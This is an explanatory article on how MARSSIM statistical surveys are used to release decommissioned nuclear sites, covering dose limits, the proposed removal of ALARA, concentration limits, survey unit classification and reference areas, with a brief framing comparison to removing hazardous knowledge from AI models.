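# Statistical surveys for releasing decommissioned nuclear sites, and what they offer for certifying knowledge removal in AI models

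## What it means to release a nuclear site, and who decides

Decommissioning means taking a nuclear facility out of service, cleaning it up and ending its license. After the cleanup, the owner asks a government regulator to release the site, which means lifting the radiological controls so that other people can use the land and buildings. Release depends on a survey in which the owner measures the radioactivity that remains on walls and floors and in soil, and uses statistics to argue that it is below a set limit. In the United States, the survey method comes from the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes jointly with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense.

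AI developers now face a similar problem. They can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and someone then has to decide whether little enough of it remains. They have no counterpart to MARSSIM, which has been in use for almost thirty years.

### What stays behind after cleanup

A facility that handles radioactive material becomes contaminated as pipes leak, dust settles into cracks and liquids soak into concrete. In a reactor, neutrons also make the surrounding steel and concrete radioactive. Cleanup crews scrub or cut away surfaces, dig up soil and ship the waste to a disposal site, but they stop well before removing every radioactive atom. The radioactive material that remains from the licensed activity, not counting natural background, is called residual radioactivity.

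Background radiation is one reason nobody can show that a site holds zero added radioactivity. Soil, brick and concrete contain uranium, thorium and potassium-40, and twentieth-century nuclear weapons tests spread cesium-137 over most of the world. The amounts vary between fields and between batches of concrete. If clean soil in a district gives readings between 20 and 40 units, a reading of 35 on the site could be all background, or 25 units of background plus 10 of contamination.

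Some contaminants, such as cobalt-60, hardly occur in nature, and for these the difficulty lies in the measurement. Radioactive decay is random, so a detector's count varies from one reading to the next. If a detector averages 100 counts a minute on clean concrete, its one-minute readings typically differ from that average by about 10 (the square root of 100), which is enough to hide contamination that adds 3 counts a minute. Over 100 minutes, a crew would expect 10,000 counts from clean concrete, give or take about 100, and could detect the extra 300 from the contamination. But contamination a tenth as strong would add only 30 counts, too few to detect. Finding it would take a hundred times longer, about a week at every spot, and even weaker contamination could still be missed. The crew also measures only a small part of the site.

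An owner can show that the added radioactivity is below a stated level, with a stated chance of being wrong. That level comes from the release criterion, the limit a site must meet before release. Regulators usually express this limit as a yearly dose or a lifetime risk to a person who uses the site.

Most owners seek release for unrestricted use. Once a regulator grants it, nobody has to monitor the site, and the next owner may build houses, grow vegetables or drill a well without asking permission. Whoever sets the limit must therefore consider residents as well as occasional visitors. The alternative is restricted release, where a fence or a clause in the property deed keeps people's exposure down, but only as long as somebody maintains and enforces the restriction.

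### The licensee and the regulator

The licensee is the company, university, hospital or public body that holds the license to use radioactive material. It plans the survey, carries it out or hires a contractor to do so, analyzes the data and writes the report. The regulator reviews the plan, inspects the work, may take its own measurements, and decides whether to release the site. Because the licensee both gathers the evidence and pays for every extra truckload of soil removed, the two sides have good reason to agree on the rules of the survey before anyone sees the data. Much of the method consists of such rules.

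Which regulator decides depends on the site. The NRC licenses commercial reactors and many other users of radioactive material, though it has transferred its authority over most of the smaller users to states known as Agreement States. The Department of Energy oversees its own sites, including the former weapons plants, and the Department of Defense has its own rules for military land. EPA is involved mainly through Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up contaminated land. One appendix in EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM) Appendices* (2026) lists the regulations of all four agencies, and another matches the steps of a radiation survey to the steps of a Superfund cleanup. Some sites have more than one regulator, and a common survey method saves the owner from surveying the same floor twice in different ways.

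### The manual and its revisions

The four agencies first published MARSSIM in 1997. They issued Revision 1 in August 2000 and updated it in June 2001, according to EPA's *Download the MARSSIM Manual and Resources*, and it remained the current edition for almost 26 years. The agencies finished a draft of Revision 2 in May 2020 and opened it to public comment in June 2021. EPA also asked its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to examine the draft, and the board delivered its *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* in March 2022. The agencies published the final Revision 2 in two volumes in July 2026.

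EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM) Revision 2 Factsheet* (2021) lists the changes and gives a reason for each. The largest is probably Scenario B, a test setup in which surveyors presume that a site meets its limit until the data show otherwise. The agencies added it for sites whose criterion is "no added radioactivity" or "indistinguishable from background". They also accepted scan-only surveys, in which a crew passes a detector over the surface and takes no fixed measurements or soil samples. They introduced measurement quality objectives, which cover uncertainty, and updated the material on instruments. For radionuclides that are hard to detect, they added ranked set sampling, in which the crew ranks several candidate spots by an inexpensive method and sends material from only some of them to the laboratory. They expanded the guidance on small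 areas of elevated radioactivity and explained more clearly the lower bound of the gray region, the range of true concentrations in which larger error rates are acceptable. They also encouraged licensees more strongly to involve the regulator while designing the survey. The remaining changes align the terminology with two sister manuals, explain how to use MARSSIM under the law on uranium mill tailings, and exclude surveys for discrete radioactive particles, tiny specks of intense activity for which the method is unsuitable. This list dates from the draft stage, but Scenario B and scan-only surveys both appear in the final appendices.

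MARSSIM is guidance, and the binding rules are in the regulations and the license. The Department of Energy (2016) described MARSSIM and its sister manuals in a presentation as "Technical Documents - Not Policy". The agencies explain in the 2026 edition that "should" marks a recommendation and that they do not intend every recommendation for every site. A licensee may use a different method if it can persuade the regulator to accept it. But a licensee that commits to MARSSIM in a plan has to follow that plan once the regulator approves it.

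MARSSIM is also limited to building surfaces and the surface layer of soil. A separate manual, MARSAME, covers materials and equipment. MARSSIM does not cover groundwater or deeper soil, and NRC staff have noted that no similar federal guidance exists for the subsurface. The gap exists because a crew can scan a field by walking a detector across it, but has to dig to scan soil three meters down. NRC staff have partly filled the gap with interim guidance that applies Revision 1 to open excavations and basements before anyone fills them in, while their surfaces can still be scanned.

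### The order of the surveys

Work on a site starts with the historical site assessment. Investigators read licenses, purchase records, accident reports and old floor plans, interview former employees and walk the grounds to find out which radioactive substances the facility handled, where, and what may have gone wrong. In the worked example in the appendices, the assessment narrowed the survey to one substance before anyone took a measurement. The Specialty Source Manufacturing Company made small sealed radioactive sources for classrooms, instrument calibration and consumer products between 1978 and 1993. It used various radioactive substances, but only cobalt-60 had a half-life (the time in which half of the atoms decay) longer than 60 days. Anything with a half-life of 60 days or less falls to under a thousandth of its starting amount in 600 days, so almost nothing was left of the others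 less than two years after the work stopped. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of a little over five years and takes about half a century to fall as far.

Crews next carry out a scoping survey, taking a limited set of measurements to check the paper record against the site. They measure where they most expect contamination, such as drains, loading docks and the floor beneath old workbenches. If they find contamination, or have good reason to suspect it, a much more detailed characterization survey follows to map how far the contamination extends, how deep it goes and how much it varies from spot to spot. Engineers use the results to plan the cleanup. The variation also largely determines how many measurements the last survey needs.

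During cleanup, crews carry out what MARSSIM calls remedial action support surveys. A technician checks the bottom of an excavation with a hand-held detector and tells the crew whether to remove another layer. These quick, rough readings show when the area is probably ready for the final survey.

That test is the final status survey, whose data the licensee uses to show that the site meets the release criterion. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* page describes it as the focus of the whole manual. It differs from the earlier surveys in how crews choose where to measure. A crew that hunts for contamination learns where the worst of it is, but its readings are a poor guide to the average level, because the crew chose them for being high. In a final status survey, a rule sets the locations of the statistical measurements, regardless of what anyone hopes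 or expects to find.

Two ideas guide planning throughout the sequence. Under the graded approach, surveyors put more effort into the places more likely to be contaminated. Under the data quality objectives process, planners write down, before each survey, the decision they have to make, the data they need to make it, and how often they can accept being wrong.

### The statistical terms

The word *sample* has two easily confused meanings in this field. Laboratories use it for a single bag of soil, while statisticians use it for the full set of measurements taken to learn about something larger. Nobody can measure all the soil in a field, so surveyors measure some of it and use the results to draw conclusions about the whole field.

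Suppose a crew takes nine measurements in a field and finds these concentrations, in becquerels per kilogram (one becquerel is one decay per second):

2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 40

The *mean* is the sum of the measurements divided by how many there are, here 72 divided by 9, or 8. The *median* is the middle value when the measurements are put in order, here 4. The mean is higher because of the single reading of 40. Without that reading, both would be 4. If the limit for the field were 6, the median would be under it and the mean over it, so somebody has to decide which one to compare with the limit. The dose to a person who spends years moving about the whole field depends on the mean.

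The *standard deviation* describes how widely the measurements scatter around their mean. The crew calculates it by squaring each measurement's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of measurements and taking the square root. The result is about 12 for all nine values and about 1.3 for the eight low ones alone. The larger the standard deviation, the more measurements the crew needs to get a good idea of the mean.

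A *hypothesis test* is a rule for making a yes-or-no decision from a sample. It begins with a *null hypothesis*, a statement that stands until the data make it hard to believe. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and we suspect that it favors heads. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses only about 1 percent of the time, so nine heads would be a good reason to reject the null hypothesis. Six heads would be no reason to reject it, because a fair coin gives six or more heads more than a third of the time. But six heads would not prove the coin fair, since a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time would also give that result quite often. Keeping a null hypothesis means only that the evidence against it was too weak, and evidence from only a few tosses is nearly always weak.

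In a final status survey, the null hypothesis is either that the radioactivity left on the site exceeds the limit (Scenario A) or that it meets the limit (Scenario B). In both scenarios, a wrong result can lead the regulator to release a site that is still too contaminated, or lead the licensee to dig up soil that was already clean enough.

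## Turning a dose limit into a concentration that can be measured

Both scenarios compare the site with a limit, which the regulations set as a dose or a risk to a person. A surveyor can measure only the radioactive material in soil or on a wall, so before the final status survey the licensee has to work out how much contamination would give someone a dose equal to the limit.

### The NRC's limit

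The rem is the American unit of radiation dose, weighted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do to the body. A millirem (mrem) is a thousandth of a rem, and the average American receives roughly 300 mrem a year from natural background radiation.

The NRC's *§ 20.1402 Radiological criteria for unrestricted use* sets two conditions. First, residual radioactivity that surveyors can distinguish from background may give an average member of the critical group no more than 25 mrem a year, including the dose from drinking groundwater. The critical group is the people who can reasonably be expected to receive the most exposure, such as a family living on the land. Second, the licensee must have reduced the radioactivity to levels "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A licensee who could cheaply get down to 10 mrem is therefore supposed to do so, but may stop at a higher dose within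 the 25 mrem limit if, for example, hauling the soil away would put more lives at risk on the roads than it would save.

In 1994 the NRC first proposed a limit of 15 mrem a year. In 1997 its staff raised the figure to 25, and a staff paper, NRC (1997), recommended applying it to all sites without a separate analysis for each, with ALARA still applying below it. The commissioners approved the rule on May 21, 1997 (Hoyle 1997, *Staff Requirements*). The general limit for members of the public was 100 mrem a year, and the NRC allowed a released site a quarter of that because someone might be exposed to several sources at once.

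For restricted release, the dose must also stay at or below 100 mrem a year if controls such as a fence or a deed restriction fail. The NRC allows up to 500 mrem if reaching 100 would be technically impossible or prohibitively expensive, or would do more harm than good, and if the licensee pays for someone to check the controls at least every five years.

### EPA's limit

EPA starts from cancer risk. At Superfund sites it aims for a lifetime risk of one in a million from the remaining pollution, and accepts up to about one in ten thousand. It applies the same range to chemicals and radioactive substances. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), a campaign group that wants stricter radiation limits, quotes a senior EPA official's 1997 remark that "radiation should not be treated as a privileged pollutant".

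The group also quotes a 2019 letter in which an EPA regional administrator explained how the agency converts between dose and risk. In guidance from 2014, EPA equated 12 mrem a year with a lifetime risk of three in ten thousand, and said that existing standards allowing more than 12 mrem a year were generally not protective enough to set Superfund cleanup levels. That risk is above EPA's stated range, but the agency does not treat the upper end of the range as a sharp line. EPA's administrator later overturned part of the letter, but the group says this did not include the passages on protective doses.

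EPA's conversion puts the risk from the NRC's limit of 25 mrem a year at about six in ten thousand. The Committee to Bridge the Gap assumes 70 years of exposure, for a total of 1.75 rem, and uses a coefficient of 1.17 cancers per thousand person-rem (one person-rem is one rem received by one person). This gives a risk of about two in a thousand. The second estimate is more than three times the first, mainly because EPA assumes that a resident moves away after two or three decades.

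EPA wants a radioactive site to pose no more risk to a person than a site contaminated with a solvent, while the NRC wants the dose from one site to fit within a total for all the sources it regulates. Neither aim determines what the other agency's limit should be. The NRC's limit of 25 mrem looks less lenient if ALARA regularly pushes doses well below it, so any change to ALARA affects the comparison.

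### The proposal to drop ALARA

In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it. The model assumes that every dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. If no dose is harmless, there is always some reason to reduce it further, and ALARA requires licensees to do so until the effort becomes unreasonable.

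The NRC announced on July 1, 2026 that it would keep the model, because it found no agreed alternative ready for use in regulation, but remove ALARA from its rules. Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the agency argued people had come to interpret ALARA as "as low as possible", sometimes at great cost and without a matching gain in health. The agency also pointed to wide differences in what licensees spend to avoid the same dose. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the NRC had considered only clarifying the word "reasonable" but decided that this would probably not end the arguments. Chairman Ho Nieh said in the press release (NRC, 2026) that "what we're eliminating is unnecessary ambiguity" and that the dose limits would stay the same.

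For workers, the NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which specific duties begin at specific doses. In one example from the proposal, training would start at an expected 100 mrem a year and individual monitoring at 500. The changes to license termination are narrower. The proposed § 20.1402 keeps the 25 mrem limit and replaces the ALARA clause with a requirement to reduce residual radioactivity to levels "where further reductions would not be justified", taking into account harms such as traffic accidents. The NRC expects licensees to keep submitting the same kinds of analysis.

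Such an analysis can be a short calculation. Suppose that removing another layer of soil would spare each of 20 residents 10 mrem a year for 70 years, a total of 14 person-rem. Zhang reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. At that rate the cleanup would be worth about $73,000, so a licensee quoted $200,000 for the work could leave the soil in place. The result depends heavily on how many people the licensee expects to live there.

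Two of the changes could still affect how clean a site ends up. The NRC would let licensees count steps they have already taken to limit contamination, such as careful dismantling, toward showing that further cleanup is unjustified. That seems a weak argument, because past care does not make the remaining soil more expensive to remove. The NRC would also explicitly let a licensee seeking restricted release use a cost-benefit analysis to show that cleaning up to the unrestricted standard is not worthwhile.

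Most of the criticism has concerned radiation protection in general. In *Comments of the Attorneys General of Illinois, California, New Mexico, Washington, Colorado* (2026), eleven states objected that the NRC had produced no data on ALARA violations or their costs. They added that letting licensees estimate the doses that trigger each duty would bring back the subjectivity the NRC wants to remove. They also objected that the agency had not explained why it wants identical license termination rules for uranium mills in every state. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), former EPA staff asked the NRC to redo the proposal entirely or abandon it. By contrast, the America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) asked the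 agency to go further and reconsider the dose limits and the linear model too.

Specialists are less clearly divided. In Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the health physicist Amir Bahadori approved of the core of ALARA but agreed that people had "consistently misinterpreted" it. He called the projected savings of $9.53 million a year for the whole industry "quite small". His colleague Nicole Martinez favored the graded approach but suspected that some changes would only introduce "a different type of subjectivity".

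The states' point about self-estimated doses applies especially to a released site. An employer can give a worker a dosimeter, but the licensee always has to calculate the dose to a future resident. However, the proposed wording still requires a licensee to justify stopping, so much depends on how rigorously NRC reviewers question that justification.

The rule is not yet final, so ALARA still applies to sites that seek release now. The comment period closed on August 31, 2026. An earlier NRC schedule listed the final rule for November 23, but a September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists it for February 17, 2027. The NRC proposes that the rule take effect 30 days after publication. The Department of Energy made a similar change to its regulations in 2025 without a public rulemaking, according to Zhang.

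### From a dose to a concentration

Whichever agency sets the release criterion, the licensee has to convert it into a concentration. The result is the wide-area limit, the average concentration across a survey unit that corresponds to the criterion. MARSSIM's symbol for it is DCGLW, from "derived concentration guideline level". Limits for soil are in becquerels per kilogram (or picocuries per gram), and those for floors and walls are in activity per unit of area.

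Converting a dose limit into a concentration starts with an exposure scenario, which describes who will use the site and how. For land, the most cautious of the common scenarios is a family that builds a house, grows some of its food and drinks from a well. For a building, the scenario may be an office worker who spends the working day inside.

The modeler then lists the pathways by which radiation could reach these people. Gamma rays come directly from the ground. Residents breathe in dust and swallow a little soil, especially the children. Plants take up radioactive material through their roots, and it ends up in vegetables or in the milk of cows that eat the grass. Rain can also wash it into the groundwater that supplies the well. The most important pathway depends on the substance. Cobalt-60 emits strong gamma rays and does most of its harm from outside the body, while plutonium is harmful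 mainly when inhaled or swallowed.

A computer code, often RESRAD from Argonne National Laboratory, adds up the doses from all the pathways. The modeler enters the depth of the contamination, the rainfall, how strongly the soil holds each element, how many hours people spend indoors and how much of their diet comes from the garden. The code then calculates the dose from one unit of concentration, year by year. The regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition, require NRC licensees to use the highest annual dose in the first 1,000 years after decommissioning. For cesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, the highest dose usually comes in the first year, but a substance that moves slowly toward a well may give its highest dose centuries later.

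The last step is a division:

wide-area limit = dose limit ÷ highest annual dose from one unit of concentration

A simplified example shows how much the scenario matters. Suppose that a person standing on a contaminated field all year would receive 0.1 mrem for each becquerel per kilogram in the soil, which is about right for cesium-137. A resident spends half the year in a house that lets through 70 percent of the radiation, a quarter in the garden, and the rest elsewhere. The direct dose is then 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25) = 0.06 mrem for each becquerel per kilogram. If home-grown food adds another 0.04 mrem, the total is 0.1 mrem, and a dose limit of 25 mrem a year corresponds to a concentration of 25 ÷ 0.1 = 250 becquerels per kilogram.

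The same field could instead become an industrial park, where someone works 1,500 hours a year indoors and 500 outdoors and eats nothing grown there. It could also become a nature reserve, where a regular visitor walks for 100 hours a year.

| Assumed user | Yearly dose from 1 Bq/kg (mrem) | Wide-area limit (Bq/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Resident with a garden | 0.10 | 250 |
| Industrial worker | 0.018 | about 1,400 |
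| Visitor to a nature reserve | 0.0011 | about 22,000 |

The soil and the dose limit are the same in every row. A field averaging 1,000 becquerels per kilogram would fail by a wide margin as farmland but pass as an industrial park. Choosing between a resident and a worker changes the allowed concentration more than fivefold, while the NRC's 25 mrem and EPA's 12 mrem limits differ only about twofold. People who argue over cleanup standards may therefore gain more by examining the exposure scenario than by contesting the dose limit.

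Unrestricted release lets the next owner use the land for anything, so a licensee who assumes it will become an industrial park is making a prediction. Under NRC guidance, the licensee may base scenarios on reasonably foreseeable land use but should also consider less likely uses. For example, a house on a former reactor site in open country is easy to imagine, while a farm in the middle of a city is much less plausible but still hard to rule out over 1,000 years.

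Small licensees can often skip the modeling. NRC staff have published screening values for common radionuclides, calculated with cautious assumptions that should suit most simple sites. A licensee who finds these values too strict can pay for a site-specific model, which often gives a higher limit but requires more data on the soil and groundwater.

The proposed 2026 rule could also change the concentration limits. Most current NRC dose calculations use methods that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended in the 1970s. The NRC would let licensees use newer methods to show compliance with the dose-based criteria in Part 20 of its regulations, which includes § 20.1402. A licensee could then derive a higher or lower concentration limit for some substances from the same 25 mrem dose limit.

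The wide-area limit applies to the average concentration over a large area. A small patch can safely have a higher concentration, up to its own hot-spot limit.

### Several radionuclides at once

Each wide-area limit uses up the whole dose. If a field contains exactly 250 becquerels per kilogram of cesium-137, its residents already receive 25 mrem, with nothing to spare for a second substance. Most reactor sites contain several, so MARSSIM has surveyors apply the unity rule. They divide the concentration of each radionuclide by its own limit and add up the fractions, and the sum must not exceed 1:

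C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

Here C is the concentration of a radionuclide and L is its wide-area limit.

Suppose the field also contains strontium-90, which has a limit of 60 becquerels per kilogram. The soil averages 150 becquerels per kilogram of cesium and 30 of strontium. Each is below its own limit, but they are 0.6 and 0.5 of those limits, which add up to 1.1, so the field fails. The cesium gives a dose of 15 mrem a year and the strontium 12.5, for a total of 27.5. If the soil averaged 100 of cesium and 24 of strontium, the sum would be 0.8 and the dose 20 mrem a year, and the field would pass.

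The rule also simplifies the statistics, because surveyors can test the sum of fractions at each measurement location against a limit of 1, just as they would test a single substance against its concentration limit. The same method accounts for other sources of dose on the site. If the groundwater will give residents 5 mrem a year, only 20 mrem is left for the soil, and the cesium limit falls from 250 to 200.

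Strontium-90 creates a practical difficulty. It emits no useful gamma rays, so a laboratory has to separate it chemically from every soil sample, whereas a gamma detector finds cesium-137 easily. If the two came from the same leak, they may occur in a steady ratio. Surveyors can then measure only the cesium and use it as a surrogate, with a lower limit that allows for the strontium they did not measure. Suppose that earlier samples showed 0.2 becquerels of strontium for every becquerel of cesium. The adjusted cesium limit is

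1 ÷ (1/250 + 0.2/60) ≈ 136 becquerels per kilogram

This works only if the ratio holds. Strontium usually moves through soil more easily than cesium, and a second leak may have had a different mix. If the true ratio in one corner of the field is 0.4, soil with 130 of cesium meets the adjusted limit but contains 52 of strontium. The sum of fractions is then about 1.4, and the residents receive nearly 35 mrem. More cesium measurements would not reveal the error, so the licensee has to send some samples from different parts of the field for full analysis.

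### A precise survey of an uncertain limit

A survey report may state that the chance of wrongly releasing a survey unit is 5 percent. That figure refers only to the concentration in the soil and leaves out any error in the exposure scenario, the uptake by plants, the movement of groundwater or the effect of radiation on the body. A critic could fairly object that the statistics make the whole result look as precise as its last step, the soil survey.

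Suppose the dose from one unit of concentration is uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.69, and the survey measures the average concentration to within 10 percent. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(0.69² + 0.10²), or about 0.70. Halving the survey's error takes about four times as many measurements and lowers the combined uncertainty only to about 0.69. In this example, almost all the uncertainty about the dose comes from the model that converts concentration to dose, and more soil sampling will not remove it.

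Modelers try to err on the side of overestimating the dose. They assume that the family is at home most of the year, eats from the garden and moves in immediately. If the real occupants are office workers, the true dose will be much lower than the calculated one. A cautious scenario therefore protects people even when its assumptions about their behavior are wrong. It helps less with possibilities the modeler did not think of, such as a second leak or a well in an unexpected place.

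Estimates of the harm from radiation also change. The Committee to Bridge the Gap points out that the National Academies' latest estimate of lifetime cancer risk is 35 percent higher than the previous one. If a limit is defined as a risk, a 35 percent rise in the risk per unit of dose cuts the permitted concentration by about a quarter. If it is defined as 25 mrem, the permitted concentration stays the same and residents run the higher risk until somebody changes the rule. EPA's risk-based approach adjusts the permitted concentration more directly to new science, but gives the licensee a less stable target.

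The objection is right about the dose, but the survey is still useful. The licensee and regulator can argue about the scenario in advance, with the assumptions written down, and then set a concentration limit. The survey then only has to test whether the soil is below 250 becquerels per kilogram, which an inspector can check with a shovel and a detector. But when a survey unit passes at 5 percent, that error rate applies only to the concentration limit, so the pass does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the residents will receive less than 25 mrem.

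## Dividing the site into survey units and ranking them by expected contamination

The wide-area limit applies to an average, so the licensee and the regulator have to agree on what area to average over. If a building has 20 rooms of equal size, 19 of them clean and one averaging ten times the limit, the average for the whole building is half the limit. The building would pass, but anyone who worked in the contaminated room would receive about ten times the permitted dose. Surveyors therefore divide a site into survey units, bounded areas of similar history and expected contamination, and each unit passes or fails as a whole.

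The size of a unit should also fit the exposure scenario behind the limit. EPA (2015) lists the modeled area of contamination among the most important assumptions in converting a dose limit to a concentration (Revision 1, overview chapter). If the modeler assumed that an office worker spends the day in one room, the average contamination over a whole warehouse is a poor predictor of that worker's dose.

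Units can also be too small. Each one needs its own set of measurements, almost regardless of its area, and each adds another chance that a clean area fails by bad luck. If 16 clean units each have a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 percent. In their 2020 draft of Revision 2, the NRC and its partner agencies considered the usual number of measurements excessive for units of up to 10 square meters indoors or 100 outdoors. They suggested that crews choose measurement spots by judgment and compare each result with the limit.

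The licensee draws the survey unit boundaries, and could dilute the readings from a contaminated room by joining it to a clean corridor. To prevent this, MARSSIM ranks areas in three classes by expected contamination, forbids units that mix classes, and recommends a maximum size for units in the two higher classes. Planners often split a single room too, separating the floor and lower walls, where spills and dust collect, from the upper walls and ceiling.

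### Sorting areas by their history

In the historical site assessment, investigators sort the site into impacted and non-impacted areas. A non-impacted area has no reasonable potential to contain radioactive material from the site's operations and needs no survey. Every other area is impacted.

EPA's *MARSSIM, Revision 1* (2000) lists this sorting among the purposes of the assessment, along with judging how likely the contamination was to migrate. Migration matters because a license shows only where people were allowed to handle radioactive material, and a drain may have carried the material under a field where nobody worked with it.

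Old records are often incomplete, and investigators may be unable to tell whether a site could contain residual radioactivity. In the flowcharts of the 2020 draft, "unknown" leads to the same branch as "yes", so the investigation has to continue.

### The three classes

Surveyors rank the impacted areas by comparing the contamination they expect with the wide-area limit. A Class 1 area has, or had before cleanup, known or potential contamination above the limit. Examples are waste stores, former burial grounds and places where a pipe leaked. A room stays in Class 1 after crews scrub it, because cleanup often leaves small patches of contamination.

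A Class 2 area may be contaminated, but surveyors do not expect the contamination to exceed the limit, and the licensee should be highly confident that no single measurement would exceed it. This class suits rooms where workers handled unsealed material, the routes they moved it along, and ceilings that airborne dust could reach. In a Class 3 area, surveyors expect no contamination or a small fraction of the limit. This class includes buffer zones around more contaminated areas and places that are probably clean but lack the evidence to count as non-impacted.

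In the agencies' draft, an area already below the limit "might" remain in Class 2 if a licensee cleaned it up further, for example to satisfy ALARA. In the final glossary, EPA states that such an area would remain in Class 2, so a licensee no longer risks a more expensive survey by doing extra cleanup.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unit, buildings | 100 m² | 1,000 m² | No limit |
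| Largest unit, land | 2,000 m² | 10,000 m² | No limit |
| Share of surface scanned | 100% | 10–100% | 10–100% |
| Measurement points | Random-start grid | Random-start grid | Random points |
| Reason to reconsider the class | Already the highest | A result above the limit, or good reason to expect one | A result at a substantial fraction of the limit |

The sizes and scanning percentages come from the NRC's 2020 draft, and the final appendices repeat the 100-square-meter figure. The number of measurements depends little on area, so the maximum sizes largely determine how densely a crew measures. Indoors, ten measurements amount to one per 10 square meters in the largest Class 1 unit and one per 100 square meters in the largest Class 2 unit. In a Class 3 field of 50,000 square meters, they amount to one per 5,000 square meters.

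Where the table gives a range for scanning, the share of the surface to be scanned depends on the relative shift, which is the width of the gray region divided by the standard deviation of the measurements. If contamination varies a lot from spot to spot compared with the margin below the limit, the relative shift is small and the crew has to scan more.

For a random-start grid, the crew picks one point at random and lays out an evenly spaced grid from it. The even spacing leaves no large gaps in which a contaminated patch could go unmeasured, and the random start prevents the licensee from choosing convenient spots. Surveyors expect no such patches in a Class 3 unit, so random points are good enough there for estimating the average, even though they may cluster and leave wide gaps.

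A classification can change during the survey. If a crew measures contamination at a substantial fraction of the limit in a Class 3 area, the licensee has to investigate, and usually reclassifies part or all of the area as Class 1 or 2. A result above the limit in a Class 2 area also leads to an investigation, and possibly to reclassification as Class 1.

The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) is surveying BONUS, a former experimental reactor in Puerto Rico. USACE's *Final Field Sampling Plan* (2026) has three Class 1 units, two Class 2 units, one Class 3 unit and four non-impacted units.

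### How the source factory was divided

The Specialty Source Manufacturing Company, the example in the appendices, had one building on 0.4 hectares of land. Workers made radioactive sources in a hall that measured 20 meters by 20 meters and was 7 meters high. The rest of the building contained offices, where the license did not allow radioactive material. The land outside had a paved parking lot and a lawn.

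| Class | Area | Survey units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor of the hall and its walls up to 2 m | 4 of 140 m² |
| 2 | Walls of the hall above 2 m | 4 of 100 m² |
| 2 | Ceiling of the hall | 4 of 100 m² |
| 2 | Pavement outside the roll-up door | 1 of 60 m² |
| 3 | Floors and lower walls of the offices | 1 |
| 3 | Remaining pavement | 1 |
| 3 | Lawn | 1 |

(These add up to 16 units, although EPA gives the total as 15.)

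The planners put the offices and the lawn in Class 3 as a precaution, rather than calling them non-impacted, even though neither the records nor earlier surveys contained any sign of contamination in either place.

The planners were less strict about the size of the Class 1 units, which are 40 percent larger than recommended, probably because of the hall's shape. A quarter of the hall has 100 square meters of floor and two strips of lower wall, each 10 meters long and 2 meters high, for a total of 140 square meters. To stay within the recommended maximum of 100, the planners would have needed at least six units with more awkward boundaries.

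They accepted the larger size on condition that their scanning instruments could still find a dangerous patch between the measurement points. The statistical test required nine measurements in each unit. On a triangular grid, that puts the points about 3.6 meters apart in a unit of 100 square meters and 4.2 meters apart in one of 140. A larger patch can fit between the more widely spaced points, and its hot-spot limit is lower because it gives people a higher dose at the same concentration, so the instruments had to detect a lower concentration. The less sensitive of the two instruments could detect 6,000 becquerels per square meter, which was below even the wide-area limit of 8,300, so it was sensitive enough for a patch of any size.

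This argument addresses hot spots but not averaging. In a larger unit, more clean surface can offset a contaminated part when the measurements are averaged. An extra 40 square meters makes only a modest difference, but the argument would be much weaker for a unit of 1,000 square meters.

An unbiased third party set the grid's starting point by taking two random numbers from a table, about 0.322 and 0.602. Multiplying each by 12 meters, the length of the unit's reference grid in both directions, put the point 3.9 meters along one axis and 7.2 along the other. The crew rounded the spacing down to 4 meters and set the rows 3.5 meters apart, shifting alternate rows by 2 meters. Ten points fell inside the unit, one more than necessary, and the crew measured all ten. The unit later failed its test, but that result applied only to the quarter of the hall it covered.

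### Choosing a reference area

If a contaminant also occurs in background, surveyors measure a reference area, a similar place that the site's operations never affected. Its soil, geology, building materials and vegetation should resemble those of the survey unit, so that its readings show what the unit's readings would have been if the facility had never existed. Surveyors normally choose it from the non-impacted areas. It can be next to the survey unit but not part of it. A site with several kinds of soil or concrete may need more than one reference area.

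Surveyors do not need a reference area if the contaminant does not occur in background and the instrument can identify it specifically. They also do not need one if they know that background is only a small fraction of the limit, such as less than 10 percent.

The factory's planners needed reference areas indoors but not outdoors, even though cobalt-60 was the only contaminant in both places. A laboratory analyzed the soil with a spectrometer, which can distinguish cobalt-60 from everything else. The counter used indoors registers beta radiation from any source, including the natural radioactivity in concrete, so the crew took background readings in a similar building on the neighboring property. They used one reference area for drywall and another for both poured concrete and cinder block, because earlier surveys had shown that those two materials could share one.

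Good matches can be hard to find on developed land. Builders bring in gravel and fill, and rain washes weapons fallout into the low parts of parking lots. According to the NRC's draft, the resulting variation is a factor of five or more within a few meters.

Suppose the limit is 30 becquerels per kilogram above background, and the true background in a survey unit is 40. If surveyors choose a reference area on granite gravel with a background of 60, a unit averaging 85 appears to have 25 of contamination and passes, although it has 45. If they choose sandy soil with a background of 8, a clean unit averaging 40 appears to have 32 and fails. More measurements would not correct either mistake, because they would only give a more precise figure for the wrong background.

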